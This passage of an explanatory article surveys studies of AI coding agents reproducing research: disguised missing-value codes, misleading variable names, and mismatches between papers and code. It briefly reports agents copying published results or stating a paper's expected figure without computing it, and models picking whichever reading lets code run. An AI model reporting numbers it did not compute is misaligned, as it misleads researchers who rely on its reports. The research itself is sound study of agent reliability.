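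In the 1996 income variable, 999,996 means that the person gave no answer. Brady and Finnigan don't explain in the paper or its supplement how they handled this missing-value code, but their archived file of commands for Stata, a statistics program, shows it. Agents without that file had to decide how to handle the code, along with three other points. The number of respondents in the analysis for each attitude varied by up to about 1,000 depending on these four decisions.

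### What the code does to an average

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the true mean income is 30,000 and 2% of the entries are the code. If nobody removes them, the computed mean is:

0.98 × 30,000 + 0.02 × 999,996 ≈ 49,400

That is 65% too high. The missing-value code distorts the standard deviation even more. If the true value is 15,000, the code raises it to about 137,000. Income's correlation with any attitude then shrinks to about 11% of its true value, assuming that people who skip the income question have the same attitudes as everyone else. A regression that includes this variable would barely control for income, and it would run without an error message.

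Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues describe the agents' various readings as defensible, so the example illustrates the danger and not a mistake they report. The mistake is also easy to avoid. With 1,000 respondents, the values might look like this:

| Income | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 19,999 | 220 |
| 20,000 to 39,999 | 560 |
| 40,000 to 59,999 | 170 |
| 60,000 to 120,000 | 30 |
| 120,001 to 999,995 | 0 |
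| 999,996 | 20 |

No respondent has an income between 120,000 and a million, but 20 have exactly the same enormous income. The median would not reveal this, because those 20 values barely change it.

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) calls such a placeholder a "disguised missing value". People can usually recognise one because it follows a pattern, lies far from the other values or is a well-known stand-in such as −99.

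In the real survey, an agent should look at each country separately. The entry for the 1996 variable at the data archive GESIS (1999) lists yearly income in Australian dollars for Australia, the midpoints of income brackets for Canada and monthly net household income for Switzerland. An income of about a million would be extraordinary in Australian dollars but modest in yen. Two lines of code are enough:

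```
for country, group in survey.groupby("country"):
    print(country, group["income"].value_counts().sort_index().tail(5))
```

This prints the five largest values in each country and how many people have each one.

Looking at the values doesn't always show which ones are missing-value codes. UK Biobank, a large British health study, usually stores "Do not know" as −1 and "Prefer not to answer" as −3, but deleting every negative number would also remove real answers. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a paper on a dementia risk score, reports that in some fields −10 means "Less than a year" and −7 means "None of the above", and that in one coding scheme every value is negative but only −818 is a non-answer. The paper used the written description of each code to identify non-answers, and recoded almost four million values in 1,336 variables.

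### People miss these codes too

Written descriptions of data only help people who use them. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, ran an experiment in a World Bank hiring process. Candidates had to estimate the effect of a teaching programme on test scores, using data whose dictionary listed 99 as the code for a missing score.

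The true effect was about zero. Leaving in the 99s produced a positive effect for about half the candidates, who had been led to expect one by earlier studies, and a surprising negative effect for the rest. Among candidates who had already shown that they could run a regression, 7.8% of those with the positive result caught the problem on that question, compared with 8.8% of those with the negative result. When they include a follow-up question, Ferman and Finamor estimate that a surprising result raises detection by 1.4 percentage points, an estimate of borderline statistical significance.

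People might do better on the survey, because 999,996 is less plausible as a salary than 99 is as a test score. Still, more than nine in ten qualified candidates missed the 99 code even though it was in the documentation they had. Missing such a code is less excusable for an agent, which can print a table of values for every column in seconds.

### An unchecked guess or an undocumented choice?

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues argue that the failures they inspected were due more to gaps in the original study's documentation than to the agents' limitations. Their best evidence is that both agents reproduced the published numbers once they had the original code.

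Whether this is fair depends on whether the agent made an unchecked guess or faced an undocumented choice. An unchecked guess is one that the available data, code or documentation could have settled if the agent had looked, such as copying `bp.R` as the licked side. A choice is undocumented when there are several reasonable options and nothing available to the agent shows which one the authors took.

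The income code involves both. What 999,996 means is a fact about the data. Whether to drop the people who have it, or keep them and fill in an estimated income, is a choice. The other three points have a similar mix:

| Point left open by the paper | What an agent could establish | What it still had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes of 999,996 | the number isn't an income | drop these people or estimate their incomes |
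| Self-employment of people outside the labour force | how many have no usable answer | drop them or count them as not self-employed |
| Education codes | what each code means, if it has the labels or codebook | where to divide the three levels of education |
| Country omitted from the country indicators | the immigration estimates don't depend on it | which country to omit |

The analysis also has a category for people outside the labour force, which would be empty if an agent dropped all of them. So they presumably count as not self-employed, at least where the survey has no self-employment answer for them.

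The choice of omitted country shouldn't affect the results the agents were trying to reproduce. A regression with an indicator for each country has to leave one out as the baseline. Changing the baseline changes the intercept and the country terms, but not the coefficient on immigration or the number of respondents, so this gap in the documentation can't explain why an agent got a different immigration effect.

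For education, the agents' instructions named the columns and the three target levels and gave mappings from the codes. It's hard to tell how much the agents still had to guess. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues list no such help for income.

The treatment of missing incomes is therefore the clearest undocumented choice. An agent could not have learned what Brady and Finnigan did by examining the survey more closely. If a published table includes the number of respondents, an agent could try each option and see which reproduces that number, though two wrong choices can also offset each other and match it. Otherwise, it can only record its choice, run the analysis both ways and report whether the answer changes.

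### The same study with and without its code

The second experiment is a good test of how much the missing information matters, because the agents and the survey data stayed the same while the instructions became more complete. Without the regression specification, Claude Code got the right sign and significance for 68.6% of the coefficients and Codex for 77.8%. Then the scores rose:

| Material supplied | Sign and significance: Claude Code | Sign and significance: Codex | Exact odds ratio: Claude Code | Exact odds ratio: Codex |
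|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression specification | 92.5% | 97.8% | 17.2% | 58.1% |
| Specification and published results | over 91% | over 91% | 14.7% | 56.9% |
| Specification, results and code | about 100% | about 100% | 100% | 100% |

An exact match requires agreement to three decimal places, so a handful of extra respondents can prevent one. The other measure requires only that the effect have the right sign and the right number of significance stars. The agents did well on that measure without the code, so the undocumented choices mostly affected the decimals.

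One of the 72 results can't match even with the code, because it has two stars in the published table but its z-score of 2.458 qualifies for only one under the table's legend.

The Codex result is the hardest for the documentation argument to explain. When Codex had the specification and the published results but no code, two runs matched at least 69 of the 72 odds ratios and z-scores exactly. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues describe these as two of five runs, though elsewhere they give ten runs per condition. Two other runs matched almost none. Since some runs got nearly everything right without the code, it was possible to recover the missing choices.

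There are two reasons to be careful here. The successful runs may have happened to use a calculation and rounding rule equivalent to Stata's, while others may have used a reasonable Python version whose results differ in the third decimal. An agent that has the published table can also copy it. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, often saw agents copying results in early versions of their experiment, and stopped showing them the results.

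### Forty-eight papers without their code

Kohler and colleagues tested 48 papers in economics and political science that human reviewers had found to be fully reproducible. A language model turned each paper into a description of its methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. The agents got this description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write the analysis from scratch.

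Kohler and colleagues tried seven combinations of model and harness (the software that connects a model to files, a terminal and tools). Between 75% and 91% of the reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have matched 68% of the signs. With the best combination, GPT-5.4 in a harness called OpenCode, over 80% of coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the original.

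Those figures leave out coefficients that the agents failed to produce, about a fifth on average. The second measure is also loose enough that an effect originally two standard errors from zero could shrink to almost nothing and still pass.

Kohler and colleagues then had a model trace the errors to their sources. It attributed the largest share to the papers, whose descriptions were incomplete or didn't match the code, and the second largest to the agents. Human checkers confirmed only 33 of 49 attributions and were unsure about ten more, so the exact shares are unreliable.

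In one study the code for Democrats is 200, but Claude Code assumed it was 100. In another, A4 and A5 indicate support for the Democrats, but Claude Code assumed A1 and A2 did. Kohler and colleagues attribute both errors to the papers, because neither paper gives the coding.

But a party code is a fact about the data, like the sign of the mouse's choice. If a survey also records how people voted, a table of party against vote would show which code means Democrat. Wherever such a check was possible, these were unchecked guesses, even though better documentation would have prevented them. A third example is a truly undocumented choice, because the paper reports an F-statistic without specifying which type, and the data would not reveal it.

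Stronger agents also had fewer errors attributed to the papers, although the papers were the same, because they more often guessed or worked out what the authors had done. An error can therefore be due to an unclear paper and still be one the agent could have avoided.

### When the agents have the code

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and code for 54 papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of 221 tasks right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. Codex produced no answer on 17.8% of tasks, often because software packages were missing or file paths worked only on the original authors' computers.

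These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Kohler and colleagues, who used different papers and a different measure. Except for ten tasks, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues also kept only results that came out identical when people ran the code three times, so the scores measure what agents can do with working code. Running the authors' code shows what they did, but not whether their paper describes it correctly.

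In the other ten tasks, necessary data or code were missing, and the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Without the paper, both agents recognised this in all ten. Access to the paper helped slightly on the benchmark as a whole, but on these tasks Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to report the expected number from the text without having computed it.

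### Why 420 claims about cancer did not reproduce

Medical records allow a rough count of how often documentation is the problem. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, built a benchmark called SEER-Repro from 20 papers that use SEER, a US cancer registry. They divided the findings into 2,190 separate claims. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, had the papers, data and documentation, and wrote its own analysis code. It reproduced 77.4% of the claims and came close on another 3.5%. Liu and colleagues classified the other 420 with a model's help and reviewed its diagnoses against the saved evidence:

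| Main reason | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data issues | 251 | 59.8% |
| Agent errors | 48 | 11.4% |
| Insufficiently specified analysis | 47 | 11.2% |
| Substitutes for unavailable software | 28 | 6.7% |
| Unresolved | 26 | 6.2% |
| Suspected errors in the evaluation | 20 | 4.8% |

Most of the data issues were missing data. For example, the registry dropped Detroit from its April 2022 release, so an agent using current files can't exactly recreate some of the older groups of patients, whatever checks it runs.

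In this benchmark, insufficient documentation and agent errors account for almost the same number of claims. In 25 of the 48 agent errors, the agent departed from the method or comparison that the paper reported, and in another 13 it selected the wrong patients. At least the first 25 can't be attributed to a missing description. In the immigration study, by contrast, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues attributed the misses they inspected mainly to documentation.

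The table can't include errors too small to make a result fail the test. Liu and colleagues count a numerical claim as reproduced if the agent's value is within 5% of the published one, so an agent that wrongly dropped 3% of the patients could still get a patient count that passes.

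## Program code with its identifiers renamed

In the mouse data, it is hard to separate the influence of a field's name from that of everything else the agent saw. A cleaner experiment changes only the name. Program code is well suited to this because renaming variables and functions consistently, such as changing every `total` to `var3`, doesn't affect what the program does. Any change in how a language model reads the code must therefore come from the names.

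Here is a small function that returns the longest entry in a list, under three sets of names:

```
# informative
def longest_word(words):
    best = ""
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > len(best): best = word
    return best

# anonymous
def func0(para0):
    var0 = ""
    for var1 in para0:
        if len(var1) > len(var0): var0 = var1
    return var0

# misleading
def latest_login(logins):
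    latest = ""
    for login in logins:
        if len(login) > len(latest): latest = login
    return latest
```

Given "Ann", "Roberto" and "Li", all three return "Roberto". A hurried reader of the third would probably say it finds the most recent login. The only clue that it finds the longest string is `len`, which measures length and keeps its name because it is built into Python.

Anonymous names remove information, while misleading names replace it with false information. A model that does badly with both may just lack the information the original names provided. If it handles anonymous names but makes mistakes with misleading ones, it is relying on the names instead of the code.

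### Names borrowed from another program

In a framework called Face/Off, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models the same programs with four kinds of names: the originals, near-synonyms, placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and misleading names borrowed from an unrelated program. Each borrowed name replaces one of the same kind, function or variable, in order of appearance, so the result still looks like ordinary code.

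The models are old: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and a few smaller ones. They received only a code snippet and could not run it.

In the matching task, a model decides whether a description fits a program, so random guessing is right half the time. In the completion task, it gets the first part of a function and writes the rest, and tests check the result. The table gives the percentage correct.

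| Model | Matching: original | Matching: anonymous | Matching: misleading | Completion: original | Completion: anonymous | Completion: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 67.6 | 57.2 | 66.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 73.1 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 79.7 | 67.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

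Matching got worse mostly because the models rejected correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of them with the original names and 39% with the misleading ones.

Placeholder names barely lowered the models' scores on code completion, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved slightly. The models could evidently finish most of these functions without meaningful names, but misleading names still cut their scores by a sixth to a third.

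Two other tasks gave similar results. When models searched for the program that fits a description, misleading names lowered their ranking score from over 90 to between 37 and 47 (100 means the right program always comes first). One-sentence summaries also scored lower, but this is weaker evidence because the score counts words shared with a human-written description, and the original names supply many of those words.

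### Choosing between the right and the wrong description

A model could score lower because it relied on the misleading names, or only because they made the code harder to interpret. To distinguish the two, Shen and colleagues had the models choose between a description of the program itself and a description of the program that the names came from.

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
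| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The study's best evidence is that three of the four models did about as well with placeholders as with the original names, yet picked the wrong program's description 21 to 27% of the time when the names were misleading. The fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo, did hardly better than a coin toss.

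Misleading names had the same effect on the summaries. The summaries were more similar to descriptions of the other program than to random descriptions, though they were still closer to the correct description.

In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo was given the first line of a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list of numbers. That line computes the mean. The model completed the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers, even though the first line still computed the mean.

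The completion scores probably overstate the problem, though. Part of the program is missing, so the remaining code doesn't fully determine what should come next, and the function's name is reasonable evidence. In another version of the same example, Shen and colleagues swapped the names `mean` and `mean_absolute_deviation`. The model then returned the mean from a function called `mean`, as many programmers would have done. Choosing between two descriptions is a fairer test because the model has the whole snippet.

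### Warnings and retraining only narrowed the gap

If the models didn't realise that names can be wrong, a warning should help. Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of warning on the summary task. In one, they showed the models renamed programs with correct answers. In the other, they told the models that the names might have been changed and to replace them with placeholders before answering. Several scores with misleading names rose, but none reached the score with the original names.

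They also retrained three small models on code with placeholders for names. The models' summary scores rose by 3.3 to 4.0 points under misleading names but fell by 1.0 to 1.8 on the original code. For one of these models, CodeT5, the gap between original and misleading names shrank from 11.0 points to 5.9, partly because its score on the original code fell. Training on an equal mix of original and placeholder code prevented most of the drop on original code but helped less with misleading names.

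In another task, renaming a variable made little difference when models had to give its type (a number, a piece of text, a list and so on). Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose type can be worked out from the surrounding code, and in each case renamed only that variable.

| Variable's name | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
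| Anonymous | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

None of the differences from the original names is statistically significant. This was a milder test, because it changed only one name and most of the types were simple. Still, it suggests that a model relies less on a name when the lines that determine the answer are in its prompt, as they were in this task. The lick times that contradict the name `bp.R` were in the same file as the field, but an agent had to load them and make the comparison.

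### Predicting what a program will output

Names should not matter when a model predicts a program's output, because the code and the input determine the answer. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested this with newer models and four kinds of renaming. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on 96 solutions to programming-contest problems.

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Terms from another field | Misleading |
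|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Every kind of renaming lowered every score. Misleading names lowered scores by at most 5.5 points, a smaller drop than in Face/Off. Strings of nearly identical characters lowered them by 7.5 to 23.8 points, presumably because the models confused one variable with another. The models were instructed to work through the program step by step, which requires telling the names apart but not knowing what they mean.

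The results were less consistent on 37 longer programs from another benchmark. Misleading names lowered Qwen3-Coder's score the most of the four, from 92.6% to 83.7%, but made almost no difference to Llama 4 Maverick's.

Familiar names can also lead a model to reproduce a memorized answer instead of computing it. Le, Pham and colleagues gave the same programs new inputs and counted how often a model returned the output for the old input. On the contest problems, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names and twice with misleading ones. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were nine and three. Some of the drop after renaming may therefore come from reduced recall of well-known programs.

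### Human readers also rely on names

Programmers use names as shortcuts too, so it's worth asking whether people do any better. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, had 50 computer science undergraduates predict the output of short programs without running them. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, then gave the same programs to seven small language models. Five of the models got fewer than a quarter right even with the original names, which leaves little room for a drop. The other two make a better comparison:

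| Reader | Original | Uninformative | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Both models did about as well with uninformative names as with the originals, but lost 11 or 12 points with misleading ones. The students lost only about two points, which could easily be chance. The most experienced students did best with misleading names, a pattern no model showed, but they were a small part of an already small group.

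The students may have stayed accurate because they could slow down and trace the code when they noticed that the names made no sense. They averaged about 140 seconds per answer with the original names and roughly a minute more after renaming. When the names were misleading, correct answers tended to take longer than wrong ones.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between programming languages. In JavaScript, accuracy fell from 43% with the original names to 26% with misleading ones, while in Python it rose from 38% to 50%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged hasty guesses. Each figure is based on about 60 answers, so I wouldn't put much weight on either change.

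Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also looked for confident mistakes by the models on 50 other programs. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words it generated, and counted a wrong answer as a confident mistake if its confidence was at least one standard deviation above average. When the misleading names were close in meaning to the originals and caused the model little uncertainty, 5% of answers were confident mistakes. When the names were far from the originals in meaning and much of the model's uncertainty fell on them, 10% were confident mistakes, and accuracy fell from 32% to 21%.

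That second group has only 80 answers, eight of them confident mistakes. Misleading names also did not make the models more confident in general. Compared with uninformative names, they raised the average confidence of wrong answers on 24 programs and lowered it on 26.

### Agents built on models from 2026

Newer models working as agents can search a whole project and run its code, so they have more ways to recover from a bad name. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The study consistently replaced each project's own names, including file and folder names, with other plausible words, so `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`.

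| Model | Solved: original | Solved: renamed | Actions per problem: original | Actions per problem: renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 11 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 98 |

So names still matter to these agents, but the loss may occur because the new names describe the code less well or because the agents no longer recognise projects they saw in training. Chen and colleagues found signs that each model remembered specific details of more than 65% of the problems.

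To separate the two, they gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that were newer than the model. This time they also reworded the problems, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it. The agent solved 17.27% with or without the changes, which suggests that memory is the main cause. But 17.27% is only 19 problems. On the older problems, the full set of changes reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about a quarter. A similar loss here would have been four or five problems, and chance could have hidden a difference that small.

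With all the changes in place, over 80% of the extra actions went into finding and understanding the code. On one problem from Django, a popular web framework, an agent needed 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones, and arrived at the same fix. The agent could solve the problem without the familiar names, but it relied on them when they were there. An agent that analyses data may rely on a plausible field name in the same way, because nothing about the name prompts a search.

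Deliberately misleading names seem to be worse than unfamiliar ones. Across six coding agents, *NameTrap* (2026) found that misleading names led to flawed code in 31.1% of cases, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. Guzmán Lorenzo's case study of Claude Opus 4.6, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), found that the model corrected misleading names in readable code, but instructions to verify names failed in a harder setting.

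None of these tests repeats the Face/Off task of choosing between two descriptions, so it's unclear how often a current model would still choose the wrong one.

### Why trusting names usually pays

People generally choose names that describe what their code does, so a model that learns from human-written code learns that a function called `sort_users` probably sorts users. This guess is usually right. Shen and colleagues make this point too, and don't recommend that models ignore names.

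Their matching scores give a rough estimate of the effect of ignoring names. If a tool replaced every name with a placeholder before GPT-4o-mini saw the code, the model would score 11.8 points higher on misleadingly named code and 8.5 points lower on well-named code. The average score would rise only if more than about 42% of programs had misleading names, and the real share is surely far lower.

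The same reasoning works as a calculation with Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief:

odds after looking = odds before × (chance of the observation if the name is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

Suppose 95% of the fields in a dataset hold what their names suggest, so the odds that a given name is right are 19 to 1. One field seems to record the side a mouse licked, but on one error trial it disagrees with the lick times. If the name is right, a recording fault would cause this on perhaps 1% of error trials. If the field holds the instructed side, the disagreement would occur on 99% of them. One such trial lowers the odds to 19 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.19, which is a 16% chance that the name is right. A second lowers the chance to 0.2%.

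So it is reasonable for an agent to believe a name before it looks at the data, but a mistake not to look, since two trials are enough to overturn that belief. The risk also grows with the number of fields. If each of 20 fields is 95% likely to match its name and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 match is only 36% (0.95^20).

Current models seem to weigh names and data in roughly this way when given both. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, a few rows from a scientific table and asked them to predict a number in another row. The researchers measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average.

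With five example rows, correct column names raised the median R² by 0.343 compared with no names. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns cut the gain to 0.046, and names from an unrelated field lowered R² by 0.063. With 100 examples, correct names added only 0.04 because the numbers alone were informative enough. Telling the models to treat the names as informative added only 0.014, so the models were already using them.

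Ma and colleagues then built tasks from physical formulas in which two inputs had identical values in every example. The examples couldn't show which input was which, so the models relied on the names, and swapping the names reversed the predicted relationship. As more examples contradicted the names, the predictions gradually shifted towards the examples. Four of the five models behaved much as Bayes' rule would predict.

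This is encouraging because it means a model can reject what a name suggests when the data contradict it. But Ma and colleagues put the contradicting rows in the prompt, and an agent that copies a field without comparing it with anything never reads the rows that would change its answer.

There is also some evidence that models represent a variable's role separately from its name. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) reports that a variable's role, such as stepping through a loop, can still be read from a model's internal activity after the variable is given a neutral name. The accuracy measure fell by at most 1.7 percentage points, to about 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This result doesn't cover names that suggest the wrong role.

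### A data field may not contain its own meaning

The results of the renaming experiments apply only partly to data. A careful reader can work out what a program does from its code, whatever its identifiers are called, but the values in a dataset may not be enough to show what they mean. For example, a column of zeros and ones could record whether there was a lick, an instruction or rain.

Even in code, names can carry information about a program's purpose that the rest of the program lacks. Le, Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise a program that plays Minesweeper. The model recognised the game when the program had its original names, but described the code line by line after they were replaced. On a set of similar programs, its score for describing the whole program fell from 87.3 to 58.7 after renaming. On contest solutions, where variable names typically have only two letters even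 before renaming, it fell from 73.4 to 70.1.

Data fields are more like the second case. Sometimes other fields settle what a field means, as the lick times and rewards do for the mouse data. Sometimes only the documentation does, and sometimes nothing in the file can. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (Helwig, 2026) recovered only part of what columns meant after removing their names. Ignoring names is therefore even worse for data than for code. An agent should treat the name as a guess, test it against other fields where possible, and otherwise ask.

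Models rarely do the last of these. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tables altered so that they no longer contained enough evidence to answer a question. In some, two columns with different meanings had the same header. If both are headed "price" and only one is before tax, the rest of the table may not show which is which. A model got full credit for declining or asking for clarification with the right reason, and half credit for noticing the problem but answering anyway. The best of eight models, GPT-5.5, averaged 24% across all the kinds of missing and conflicting evidence. Models were especially poor at noticing conflicts, and often used whichever interpretation let the code run.

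## Papers whose code does something different

An agent that fails to report a conflict between a paper and its code may have compared them and missed the conflict, or may never have compared them. One way to tell these apart is to give a model both and ask only where they disagree. If models do this well, agents mostly need to be told to check. If models do it badly, agents can't reliably find conflicts even when told to check.

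Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, ran this test on 22 models with 635 discrepancies, 92 real and 543 synthetic. A discrepancy has to change the science. Ordinary bugs don't count, nor do default settings that a user can change to the paper's values, nor routine details such as adding a tiny number to a denominator. There are three types:

| Type | Real example | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
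| Difference: the code does something other than what the paper describes | the paper averages a score, the code takes its maximum | 51 | 424 |
| Paper omission: the code has an important step that the paper leaves out | the code squeezes two parameters into the range 0 to 1 | 29 | 64 |
| Code omission: the code lacks a step that the paper describes | the paper trains on original and altered images, the code only on altered ones | 12 | 55 |

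A second label identifies the part of the research affected: the algorithm, the model, the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the evaluation, the data or the training. Algorithm and loss account for about half of the real cases.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych drew the real discrepancies from user reports and published attempts to reproduce papers. They collected 10,636 user reports from 1,890 code repositories on GitHub, had a small language model pick out 232 candidates, and kept 59 after reading them. GPT-5 extracted another 132 candidates from 171 reproduction attempts, and the researchers kept 65. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each discrepancy they had kept against the paper and the code, and the researchers decided the cases where the two models disagreed. That left 92 discrepancies in 72 papers, mostly about AI. The set leaves out mismatches that nobody noticed, which may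 well be harder to find.

The synthetic examples come from 204 papers, half of them from outside computer science. GPT-5 edited each paper's code so that it contradicted the text, typically by adding or removing two or three lines.

### A confidence score that is always 0 or 1

In one of the real cases, a language model answers the same question several times, and the paper defines its confidence as the share of correct answers. The function `calculate_confidence` receives a list with 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and returns the largest value in the list. With ten answers, two of them correct, the results would be:

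```
scores = [0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0]
sum(scores) / len(scores)   # 0.2, the paper's definition
max(scores)                 # 1, what the code stores as "confidence"
```

A model with a 20% chance of getting each answer right would receive a confidence of 1 on 89% of questions (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The code uses these confidence values to build training data, so the next model would learn to be certain about questions it usually gets wrong.

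The code also computes the average but doesn't store it as the confidence. A reader who searches for the averaging step will find it and may stop there. The stored values are better evidence of the mismatch, because an average of ten answers can take eleven values and this column would contain only two.

In another case, "min" has different meanings in the paper and its code. The paper penalises negative values of a quantity ξ with the formula min(ξ, 0)², and the code, in simplified form, has `torch.clamp(xi, min=0)**2`. In the code, `min=0` sets a lower limit, so the function returns the larger of ξ and 0. When ξ is −3, the paper's penalty is 9 and the code's is 0. When ξ is +3, the paper's penalty is 0 and the code's is 9.

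### The best models found fewer than half

Each model got the paper's text and the code in one long prompt and wrote a list of discrepancies. It couldn't run anything. A separate model judged whether any item on the list matched the known discrepancy, and its judgments agreed well with the researchers' own.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini tied for first place, finding 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). GPT-5 found 38, and the weakest models found three. With only 92 cases, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the order of the top few models means little. GPT-5 found a much higher share of the synthetic discrepancies, 70.0%, but it had written them itself.

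The models missed many discrepancies, but most of those they reported were real. For 20 of the papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand the reports that matched no known discrepancy, and found that 86% of GPT-5's, 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 67% of GPT-OSS 20B's were correct. Adding the correct reports to the list brought it to 129 discrepancies, more than six per paper, and none of the three models had found more than 56% of them. One of GPT-OSS 20B's recurring mistakes was failing to connect a variable in the code with the same quantity under another name in the paper.

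So these models miss far more discrepancies than they invent. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that missing them is worse, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but has no reason to look again at a discrepancy the model didn't report.

The dataset also helps to separate recognising a discrepancy from finding one. It includes 80 real discrepancies that both GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had confirmed when given someone's description of the problem. Without a description, GPT-5 found 45% of them and Gemini found 50%. These results don't measure how reliably models confirm discrepancies in general, because the selection favoured cases they could confirm, but they do suggest that searching is the harder part.

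### Omitted details, long inputs and unfamiliar papers

Paper omissions were the hardest to find. Across the real and synthetic sets combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 63% of code omissions, 56% of differences and 42% of paper omissions. To find code omissions, a model can check whether the code includes everything the paper describes. To find paper omissions, it has to judge which details in the code matter, because code is full of details that no paper would mention. The handling of missing incomes in the immigration study is a paper omission.

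Models also found fewer discrepancies when the input was longer. The median paper and its code together came to about 57,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), and more than a quarter of the papers exceeded 100,000 with their code. The table shows the percentage of discrepancies found, grouped by how far into the code the model had to read to reach the last relevant file.

| Model | Up to 32,000 tokens | 32,000 to 64,000 | 64,000 to 131,000 | Over 131,000 |
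|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5 | 62.9 | 53.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75.1 | 59.5 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4 | 55.7 | 41.9 | 37.3 |

Gemini's context window holds over a million tokens, so a lack of space doesn't explain its drop. Subtler discrepancies in larger projects could contribute to it.

Most of the leading models did worst on papers from 2025, which largely postdate their training data. They may have relied partly on memory for the older papers, though newer papers could differ in other ways. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych supplied only the code, the eight best models still found 20.8% of the real discrepancies on average, compared with 39.9% when they had the paper too. Without the paper, they must have used comments and instructions in the repository, or what they remembered of the paper. An agent working on a laboratory's unpublished data can't count on such memories.

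### Reading from the paper to the code and back

A single model tends to take a claim from the paper and look for the matching code, according to Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*. That can't reveal a step that exists only in the code. Their system, also called Dude, splits the work among several agents and goes in both directions:

1. A paper agent lists the claims that someone could verify in the code. If a claim depends on another publication, it looks that up.
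2. A code agent searches the repository for each claim and marks it as matched, partly matched, mismatched or not found, with an explanation.
3. Two further agents go over the explanations. If the code agent assumed a detail that the paper doesn't give, one of them rewrites the claim from the paper's text and the other checks the code again. They do this for at most two rounds.
4. Another code agent looks for important steps that the list of claims doesn't cover.
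5. Another paper agent discards the steps that don't matter for this paper and looks for the rest in the text.
6. A coordinator merges the results. A claim without code is a code omission, a step without text is a paper omission, and a partial match or mismatch is a conflict.

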